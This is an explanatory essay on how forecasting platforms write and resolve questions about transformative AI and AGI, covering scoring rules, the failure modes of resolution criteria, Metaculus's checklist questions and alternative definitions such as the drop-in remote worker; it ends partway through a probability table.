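# How forecasting questions define the impact of transformative AI

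## What a forecasting question is and what it has to settle

A forecasting question asks about the future in terms precise enough for someone to check the answer later. The answer may be yes or no, a date or a number. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which events settle it and how. While the question is open, forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. Once the outcome is clear, a resolver (a person, a panel or an organisation) applies the criteria. Forecasters then gain or lose points or money based on the probability they gave the actual outcome.

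Many such questions now concern artificial intelligence. Some are narrow, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a given test by a given date. Others concern the far larger claim that AI will change society as deeply as the steam engine did. No statistical office publishes a figure for how much society has changed, so the question writer has to substitute something that people can look up or judge, such as a growth rate, a list of abilities, an opinion poll or the verdict of a named expert. Most of the difficulty with these questions comes from that substitution.

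### How the platforms run a question

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, a site where people forecast mainly for points, though some tournaments carry cash prizes. Any logged-in user may propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and help edit them. Each question has an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, after which nobody can change a forecast; and an expected resolution date. Forecasters enter a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions and spread probability over a range on questions about a date or a number. The site publishes a "community prediction", the median of the forecasts with recent ones weighted more heavily.

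Only Metaculus administrators may resolve a public question on the site. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and the administrators follow their wording even where the background notes suggest a different answer. Sometimes they close a question without an answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled such a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score.

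The scoring exists to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. A person who believes that a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a six would then do better, on average, by answering 5% than by answering 17%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this example to explain why the site works with the logarithm of the probability instead. That is a "proper" scoring rule, one under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. For a yes/no question the site's Baseline score comes to

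100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An answer of 50% earns nothing either way. An answer of 80% earns +68 if the outcome is Yes and −132 if it is No, so someone who really believes 80% can expect about 28 points. Exaggerating to 90% changes the two scores to +85 and −232, and the expectation falls to about 21.

Metaculus also computes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It averages scores over the whole period the question was due to stay open, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without that rule, forecasters could game a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, because only a Yes can resolve the question early.

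Manifold is a market that uses play money called mana. Every new user gets 1,000. A share in Yes pays one mana if the answer turns out to be Yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 implies a 75% chance of Yes. Traders who think the chance is higher buy shares, which pushes the price up. Anyone can open a question, and whoever opens it also settles it, using their own judgement if they like. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. Moderators or staff can also annul a question by marking it "N/A", which cancels the trades and returns the mana.

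Kalshi and Polymarket use the same kind of contract with real money, where a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. Kalshi determines the result itself, using the contract's terms and data from a source agency named in the contract, as its *Market Outcomes* explains. Polymarket leaves this to its users. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. If someone does, a new proposal opens another two-hour dispute period. If that proposal is also disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, and the whole process takes four to six days. Only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote, a company spokeswoman said in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (2026).

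Polymarket warns its traders that a market's rules, not its title, decide the result. The rules matter even for events that millions of people watch live. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" there drew about $57 million in trading. She then appeared briefly in the background of another singer's half-time show, without a microphone. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as performing, although everyone could see what had happened. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026), a lawyer's account of the dispute, traces it to the rules' failure to define "perform".

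### Target, proxy, criteria and resolver

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises against asking simply whether the United States will decline as a world power, because the question struggles to pass what the site calls Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. The test, named after the political scientist who studied the accuracy of expert predictions, is whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could give a definite answer. A clairvoyant would see trade figures, treaties and wars, but would still have to decide what "decline" means. Metaculus therefore suggests several narrower questions, including whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of countries by GDP before 2050.

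American decline is the target, which is what the writer wants to find out about. The relative size of the US economy is the proxy, a checkable quantity that stands in for the target. The criteria are the question's exact wording, which specifies first place in this ranking before 2050. The resolver is the Metaculus administrator who will check the IMF's table.

Each of these can fail to match the next. A more populous country could overtake the American economy while American alliances and armed forces stayed as strong as ever, and the proxy would then no longer track the target. The wording can also fail to capture the proxy. The IMF publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for price differences between countries. China has been ahead for years on the adjusted measure, so a carelessly worded question would already have been answered on the day it opened. If the IMF stopped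 publishing these figures, the site's default policy is for administrators to look for an equivalent source, and somebody would have to decide what counts as equivalent.

With AI the gap between target and proxy is wider, since people disagree about what the target is in the first place.

### What "transformative AI" means

The definition that question writers most often have in mind comes from a grant-maker. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was deciding in 2016 whether to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and it wanted a term for the kind of AI that would matter most. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supplied one in two versions. In the loose version, the term covers any AI that sets off a transition as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or bigger. Karnofsky conceded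 that this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
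- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky thought that anything on this list would "likely (though not certainly)" satisfy the loose version as well. He reasoned that AI that could carry out research so broadly would probably speed it up dramatically, and that AI that could do most paid work would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also thought a system with such wide abilities would probably far exceed humans in some fields and so meet another item on the list.

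Karnofsky mostly doesn't explain why he says "not certainly", but the reasons are clear from the wording of the items. The item about jobs describes what AI systems could do, and a system could meet that description while the world had hardly changed, because employers might not use it or governments might not allow it. The item about science does require a transition, but it requires only that AI could have done the research behind it. Karnofsky himself remarks that systems able to work unaided might in practice work alongside human scientists. Only the item about weapons and surveillance strictly entails the loose version, because it restates that version.

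As he acknowledges, AI might also meet the target without fitting any of the three descriptions. For example, it could set off a new industrial revolution purely as an assistant to human researchers, while always needing them. The list is therefore neither quite a sufficient condition for the target nor a necessary one.

Two of the three items also rely on the comparison they were supposed to clarify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what it would take for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The item about jobs is the only part of the 2016 definition that a resolver could try to check without first forming a view on the course of history. Later question writers have often used thresholds for economic growth instead.

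Readers can also easily underestimate the size of the change. In a later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, the organisation stressed that it meant an extremely large change, and that people who speak of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution" usually, and legitimately, mean something smaller. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years of May 2016 at 10% or more, which would have seemed far too low to a reader who took "transformative" in its everyday sense.

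Transformative AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. According to Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effects on the world, through channels such as the economy and state power. Either could exist without the other. Karnofsky imagines systems that lack many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. A laboratory might also build an AGI that changes daily life little because it costs too much to run or the law keeps it out of most workplaces.

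Questions about AGI and questions about transformative AI require different evidence. A resolver can settle a question about AGI by testing a system. To settle one about transformative AI, the resolver has to examine how the world has changed, perhaps years after the decisive system appeared, and decide how much of the change AI caused.

### Six ways a question can fail

Around 2019, a project called Parallel Forecast compiled a dictionary of AI terms so that question writers would not have to define every term from scratch. Its *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways a question can miss the uncertainty it was meant to capture.

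The most obvious problem with forecasting questions is ambiguity. A term such as "AGI" means different things to different readers, so two people who expect exactly the same future can give forecasts of 20% and 70%. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways people have tried to make "human-level AGI" checkable, according to Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023).

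Underspecification is a gap in a question's resolution rules. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article then finds that the software makes fewer errors in some domains but more in most others, the resolver has no rule for deciding whether that counts as a Yes, even if every word of the criteria is clear.

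A forecasting question can be easy to resolve and still produce a useless answer. Suppose a question asks whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024, and the US government takes over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing. Ford has a research division for self-driving cars, so the answer is technically Yes. Parallel Forecast calls this a spurious resolution, meaning that the outcome meets the written criteria but not the intention behind them.

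The trivial pathway is harder to spot, because the answer can be correct in letter and in spirit. One example is a question about when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hardcoded knowledge. The writer wanted to learn how fast AI was getting better at predicting the behaviour of physical objects. But few people entered the yearly competition, and results had even declined, so a sensible forecaster would have ignored the physics and asked whether anyone with money and skill would try. Years without a superhuman result would have reflected a lack of interest and shown almost nothing about how hard the task was. Any question that depends on somebody running a particular test or publishing a particular figure can fail in the same way.

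A question can also go wrong because of the number it uses as a threshold, a problem Parallel Forecast calls failed parameter tuning. It compares the date when machines could do 100% of jobs with the date when they could do 99.999%. The two dates might be far apart, because a few odd occupations ("underwater basket weaving") could resist automation for uninteresting reasons. A writer who chooses 100% is then unintentionally asking when machines could do those few jobs.

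The last failure is that a question can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the world ends, nobody will be around to collect a reward, so a forecaster asked whether it will end in 2024 does best to enter the lowest probability the platform allows, whatever they believe. A proper scoring rule cannot fix this, because it guarantees honesty only if the forecaster gets, and cares about, the score in every possible outcome.

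Ambiguity and underspecification are faults in the criteria, and careful drafting reduces both. Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways come from a mismatch between the proxy and the target, which more careful drafting may not fix. For example, a writer can define "superhuman", "Angry Birds" and "hardcoded" precisely and still end up with a question that measures whether anyone entered the competition.

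### Easy to settle, or worth asking

The surest way to avoid these problems is to ask about something small. In January 2026, Polymarket had a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, cited it as an example of where the new money was going. A resolver can settle such a question by counting tweets, but it is less clear who needed the forecast.

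Manifold's founders made a similar complaint when they launched the site, arguing that markets that insist on objective criteria end up with narrow questions, chosen because they are easy to settle. Their remedy was to let each question's creator judge the outcome, which causes problems that later sections discuss. Metaculus relies more on objective criteria. Under its guidelines, moderators should reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. For a few questions that could rank in the top 1% on the site for impact, Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council" of one or more named people who decide the outcome.

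Sempere, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, sees two options for handling a vague concept and likes neither. Question writers can spend little effort on definitions and accept that forecasters will be talking about slightly different things, or they can specify the concept as exactly as possible, which takes a great deal of work. He thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions, and because these are so hard to produce for AI, he considers the subject a rather bad fit for forecasting. He thinks asking several overlapping questions about the same concept would partly help, though it would add even more work.

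In one of his own attempts, his group had to define a "leading lab". They settled on any lab that had, within the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. A list of names would have become outdated as soon as a newcomer overtook the labs on it, and might have left out important Chinese labs. The definition they chose is precise, but it includes rather many labs. It also depends on good records of the size of training runs, which may not exist when the question has to be resolved.

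Sempere's main concern about precision is the labour it takes, but his remarks on automation also show that a precise question can miss the change it is meant to measure. A question about the share of work that machines have taken over needs a list of the work, and the list describes jobs as people do them today. But a business may design a new menu and a new kind of meal around what machines do well, without ever automating its existing restaurant. Sempere points out that portable music players did not automate the concert hall, and a forecaster in 1970 who had carefully defined the automation of concerts would have been watching the wrong thing. Karnofsky's item about jobs has the same weakness. It fixes the tasks of 2016, which makes it easier to check, but AI could remake the economy in a way that leaves many of those tasks undone.

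## Necessary conditions and checklists of abilities

A question writer who wants to know when AGI will arrive can ask about something that any AGI should be able to do, such as passing a school mathematics exam. However, a much narrower program might pass the exam too. Writers usually respond by requiring more abilities, but a real AGI may then fail one of the requirements. Simple algebra shows how large both errors can be.

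### How a forecast on a proxy relates to the target

Let T be the target and R the event that the resolution criteria describe. Then

P(R) = P(R|T) × P(T) + P(R|not T) × P(not T),

where P(R|T) means the probability of R if T is true. When R is a necessary condition for T, P(R|T) equals 1. P(R) is then P(T) plus the chance that R happens without T, so a forecast on R gives only an upper bound on P(T).

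Suppose the target T has a probability of 0.20, and R is certain if T is true but has a 0.30 chance of happening if T is false. Then P(R) = 1 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.44. Reading that 44% as the probability of T overstates it by more than a factor of two. Even after R has happened, T is still more likely false than true, since Bayes' rule gives P(T|R) = 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45.

A reader who sees only the 44% can't infer the 20% unless they also know how likely R is without T. The forecast would also be 44% if T were 44% likely and R never happened without it, or if T were impossible and R were 44% likely anyway.

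Suppose the writer requires four abilities, and each has a 90% chance of being on record once T is true. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are on record is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So even when AGI exists, the question fails to resolve Yes about one time in three. If the four aren't independent, the chance that all of them are on record could be as high as 90%, if the same systems tended to pass or fail everything together, or as low as 60% in the worst case.

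The longer list makes a Yes more informative. If each ability also had an independent 30% chance of appearing without the target, all four would do so less than 1% of the time. With P(T) at 0.20 as before, P(R) is about 0.14 and P(T|R) is about 0.95. A Yes would be close to conclusive, but the forecast of 0.14 would now understate the target's 0.20 chance. If the question asks for a date, it resolves to the date of the last item to be achieved, however odd that item is.

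One remedy is to require most of the listed tasks rather than all of them. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, describes his bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI can perform at least 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027. If AI had an independent 90% chance of managing each task, it would have a 35% chance of managing all ten but a 93% chance of managing at least eight. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

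Even when two failures are allowed, people can still disagree about whether AI has done a particular task. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that no AI had done any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, according to a forum thread titled *On Progress Toward AGI*. One of the ten is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems did this for some very long proofs in 2026, so the panel may have to decide what "arbitrary" requires.

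### The "weakly general" AI question

The best-known checklist is on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which somebody would publicly describe a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
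- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. The question resolves on a demonstration, or on a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system can do all this. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used nearly the same criteria to define AGI itself. The words "weakly general" were added later.

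The well-known claim that AI has met every clause except the Atari game comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who posted it on X on 14 February 2026 and returned to it on 10 March. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he listed GPT-4.5 as having met the Loebner clause, GPT-3 the Winograd clause and GPT-4 the SAT clause. In a remark quoted in gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Mollick also suggested that one of the AI labs could now finish the game.

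He credits three different models in his list, but the question requires a single system. That may not matter much, since newer models can generally do what older ones did. However, the evidence varies more in strength from clause to clause than his list suggests.

GPT-3 didn't meet the Winograd clause as written. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that it scored just under 90% on the original Winograd problems, but 77.7% on Winogrande, the harder version that the question gives as its example. GPT-4 also fell short of 90% on Winogrande, scoring 87.5% according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Google's ST-MoE had reached 96.1% in 2022 after training on the task itself, so AI had passed the threshold, but with a specialised version of a language model. Developers have since largely moved on to harder tests. Few people would doubt that a leading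 model of 2026 could score 90%, but a strict resolver would still want to see a test result.

The SAT clause has held up better. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, at about the 89th percentile. Retellings of Mollick's post have misreported the 75th percentile as a score of 75%. The clause calls for images of whole pages, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 images only where a problem needed them, but later models read such pages without difficulty. The original wording also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Hardly anyone outside a lab could check that, and later copies of the question leave it out.

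### Why an Atari game from 1984 is on the list

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because the player must get through a long series of ladders, ropes and jumps before scoring any points. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) described a DeepMind system that matched or beat a professional games tester on many Atari games but scored nothing on this one. The program in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda et al., 2018) received a reward for reaching screens it couldn't yet predict. It beat the average human score and occasionally finished the first level, which has 24 rooms.

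But that program played for far more than 100 hours. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and game-playing programs of that period commonly used hundreds of millions. The clause therefore tested how fast a system learns, which was a reasonable requirement for a general AI in 2020.

Language models have made the clause harder to interpret. Their training data includes descriptions of the game, possibly even complete walkthroughs, and a model that follows a route memorized from that data has hardly learned the game from its screen. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the closest recent evidence, though it concerns a different game. In September 2026 an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The run took about 24 hours and used 3,336 calls to the software that controlled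 the game. The model spent most of that time thinking while the game stood still.

Pausing might be acceptable under the Metaculus clause, which counts the equivalent of real-time play. But the *Portal* software also gave the model its character's position, and the clause allows the model to use only what is on the screen. Still, since a model has finished a modern puzzle game, a current model could probably explore 24 rooms of an old one with a suitable set-up. So the clause has become a trivial pathway. It may remain unmet because no lab has a reason to spend time on it, the same problem Parallel Forecast found with Angry Birds.

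The forecasts fit that reading. In March 2023 the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI in about two years (*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). By late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027. In July 2026 it was 3 September 2027, according to Metaculus, with a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026. The question was still open in late October 2026. *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in March Mollick, citing the writer Stefan Schubert, pointed out that forecasters expected "weak AGI" later than they had before ChatGPT came out. AI had improved enormously in the meantime, so a closer reading of the criteria is a more likely explanation for the later dates than slow progress. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which stood at 29% in March 2025, was betting No because of the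 Atari game and the word "unified".

### A clause that depends on a prize nobody awards

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, founded a yearly contest in 1990 in which chatbots tried to pass as human. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal. The silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges in a text conversation, and no program ever won it.

The contest's format and difficulty changed over the years. Stuart Shieber's critique, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that the organisers of the first contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. By 2018 the finals had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges. *On the Loebner silver prize (a Turing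 test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out these rules and argues that the silver prize was the hardest of the four clauses because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The post also notes that the 2018 bronze medal winner fell far short of silver.

The Loebner Prize contest ran for the last time in 2019, without judges, and then closed. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years later and drew five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous about a month after it opened, probably because no organiser remained to award a medal. Under the labels Metaculus has used since 2023, the question would likely have been "Annulled".

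The weakly general question avoids this problem because it requires only a test *of the type* that would win silver, but the resolver must then decide which year's contest to imagine. Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, since past judges had given the bots Winograd-style problems. They have still had to judge from tests that other people designed for other purposes. Metaculus also ran a separate question on the same threshold, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed by December 2024 with a community forecast of 60%.

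### What GPT-4.5 passed

The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes said which was the person. The judges were students at the university and paid participants from an online panel. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

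This result depended heavily on the instructions, which told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, also without a character, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. ELIZA is the less capable program, so the judges were partly responding to a manner of speaking.

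The study's chats lasted five minutes, a fifth of a round in the 2018 Loebner finals, and its judges had no training in exposing machines. It shows that a model could pass as human with ordinary people in a short chat. It didn't test whether the model could fool experts for an hour or two, follow a plan over several days, or do anyone's job. Mollick's claim that GPT-4.5 met the Loebner clause is therefore generous, at least on the administrators' reading.

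### The "general" AI question

A second Metaculus question sets a higher bar. The wording appears in full on Manifold, where a market copies it: Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for humans, when somebody equips it with suitable robot hardware;
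- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

AI has already passed the 90% average. Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023 by sampling many chains of reasoning for each question, and later models reached that score with simpler methods. A well-informed AI would not necessarily meet the 75% floor, however, because the dataset can penalise knowledge in virology. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked the dataset by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that gave the right answer every time could fall below 75% in that subject, because the official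 answers are wrong or the questions have no single right answer.

APPS dates from 2021, and the developers of leading models now report results on newer, harder programming tests. Models that complete day-long software tasks can very probably solve the interview exercises in APPS, but few people besides Metaculus forecasters care whether a model has a public score of 90% on them.

The model car and the two-hour test are harder to count as passed, because labs don't routinely run a standard version of either and somebody would have to organise a demonstration. The car clause also makes robotics part of the definition. An AI that could do all the world's office work but couldn't use a screwdriver would fail the clause, though it could easily be transformative. In July 2026 the community's median for this question was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028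 and October 2036. This question was also still open in late October.

Developers could also settle the question by credibly stating that their system meets the criteria, and a special committee could settle it by majority vote. Resolving the question therefore depends less on someone testing a system with a model Ferrari, but forecasters also have to predict what a company will choose to announce.

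Some forecasters consider the list too weak, however difficult it is to satisfy. In March 2023 David Mathers commented that the Metaculus definitions don't require anything inherently transformative, such as automating all labour. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* criticises the weakly general question, but its argument applies more widely. Somebody could fine-tune a single language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game, and the result would count as "unified" without being good at much else. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would consider it absurd to call the system that resolves the harder question AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence. The criticism is still right about what the list leaves out, since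 none of its clauses involves learning a job or finishing a project that takes a month.

A list can therefore be too strict in some ways and too lax in others. The car and the faulty virology questions lower P(R|T), while the lack of any long task raises P(R|not T).

### Is a long Turing test necessary for AGI?

The ability to withstand hours of expert questioning looks like the strongest candidate for a single ability essential to AGI. Matthew Barnett defined a test of this ability in detail for another Metaculus question. The people competing against the AI have doctoral-level expertise in a science or engineering subject, the judges are experts in AI, and each interview lasts at least two hours.

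Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter *AGI Friday*, tried to create a market that wouldn't resolve Yes on a technicality. In an early version of the rules on Manifold, he called a test like Barnett's necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because he thought a system might stay coherent for a couple of hours but no longer. He was trading in the market, and told others to wait to trade until the definition was clear.

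Traders objected to the word "necessary". One argued that an honest AI would admit to being an AI when a judge asked, so the rule made deception a requirement for AGI. Reeves suggested that the humans could also pretend to be machines, so that asking would not help the judges. He was also willing to edit the humans' replies and insert delays so that the judges could not rely on typing speed. The trader replied that this was far from a simple Turing test and that nobody would ever run it.

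Another trader argued more generally that a Turing test measures human abilities plus the skill of imitating a human, which people don't need because they are already human. Harder tests demand more of this extra skill. On this view, even an AI capable of ruling the world would probably fail if experts could study it closely enough, because they would always find some input that revealed it was an AI.

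Reeves thought such problems were fixable, but he changed the rules. In the later text of Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the answer to whether passing a long Turing test counts is "Not necessarily", and passing is neither necessary nor sufficient. The traders had persuaded him that P(R|T) might be well below 1 for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. He was right to change the rules, because although clever design might overcome the objection about honesty, any version of the test might never be held, and more elaborate versions are less likely to be.

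His decision also affects other markets, because in November 2025 a moderator made Reeves's market the baseline for a series that includes Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. If his market rules out AGI up to a given year, the market in the series for that year resolves No.

### The drop-in remote worker

Reeves relied mainly on the idea of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that an employer could use in place of a human who works online. The idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his description, which Khoja quotes in *AI and Its Consequences*, the agent joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can spend weeks completing a big project on its own.

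In April 2025 Reeves proposed that AGI exists when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for wanting a human. He allowed for exceptions only at the extremes, where an employer might still do better with a rare, very expensive star or a barely literate worker who saves money. Speed and cost count together, so a slower AI can qualify if it is cheap enough. A week later he was considering a Google DeepMind scheme that ranks AI as "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso", but had not yet chosen between those levels.

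The advantage of this definition over model cars and Atari games is that somebody will certainly run the test, because employers have money at stake in finding out whether an AI can do a job. But Reeves's rule concerns what employers would prefer if law and reputation didn't matter, and a resolver can observe only what they do. Traders also disagree about whether the idea is strict enough. In a discussion on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one complained that it leaves out the ability to keep learning from experience. Another replied that a true drop-in worker would be harder to build than a system that learns continually, and would probably arrive a year or two later. They disagree about how much of a job an AI has to take over before the term applies.

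*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the candidate has to carry out work tasks instead of holding a conversation.

The closest existing measurement is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours each on average. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about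 21%.

A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very fast progress on work that people had paid for, but the index covers only part of what Aschenbrenner described. Its projects come with a complete brief, and it leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. An employee gets unclear requests, asks colleagues what they mean and remembers the answer next month. A score of 100% would therefore be close to necessary for a drop-in remote worker, but not sufficient. It may not be strictly necessary, because an AI could replace most clerical and support staff while still producing poor animations.

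### A score in place of a threshold

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.), also from October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design test batteries. It divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

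A score can show which abilities are missing and record partial progress, whereas a checklist stays at No until its last item is done. Both models, for example, got zero for storing long-term memories because they couldn't carry what they learned in one conversation into the next. A question about the score in a given year would give forecasters more information than a question that asks only for a date.

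But adding up the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The paper warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. A question writer could require full marks in all ten areas, but that would bring back the checklist and its multiplication problem. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice. Psychologists identified these abilities by studying people, in whom they tend to go together, but they plainly don't in AI.

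The two projects produced very different figures in the same month, although Hendrycks worked on both. GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI scale, where 100% matches a well-educated adult's mind, and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. Both figures can be correct because finishing a project requires many abilities at once. A serious gap in any one of them can ruin the result but lowers the AGI score by only a few points. Forecasters would expect very different things of the following year depending on whether they heard that AI was "57% of the way to AGI" or that it could do 1.7% of remote work, even though both figures rest on careful definitions.

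Definitions change forecasts in the same way. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, twenty years after Metaculus' median for "general" AI. The forecasters also differed, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap. But the panel's definition sets a far higher standard than Metaculus', which requires a system to pass a chat test and two benchmarks and assemble a model kit.

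### Multiplying the necessary steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest used a strict definition of AGI, roughly an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke this down into ten events they considered necessary and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

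| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
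| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
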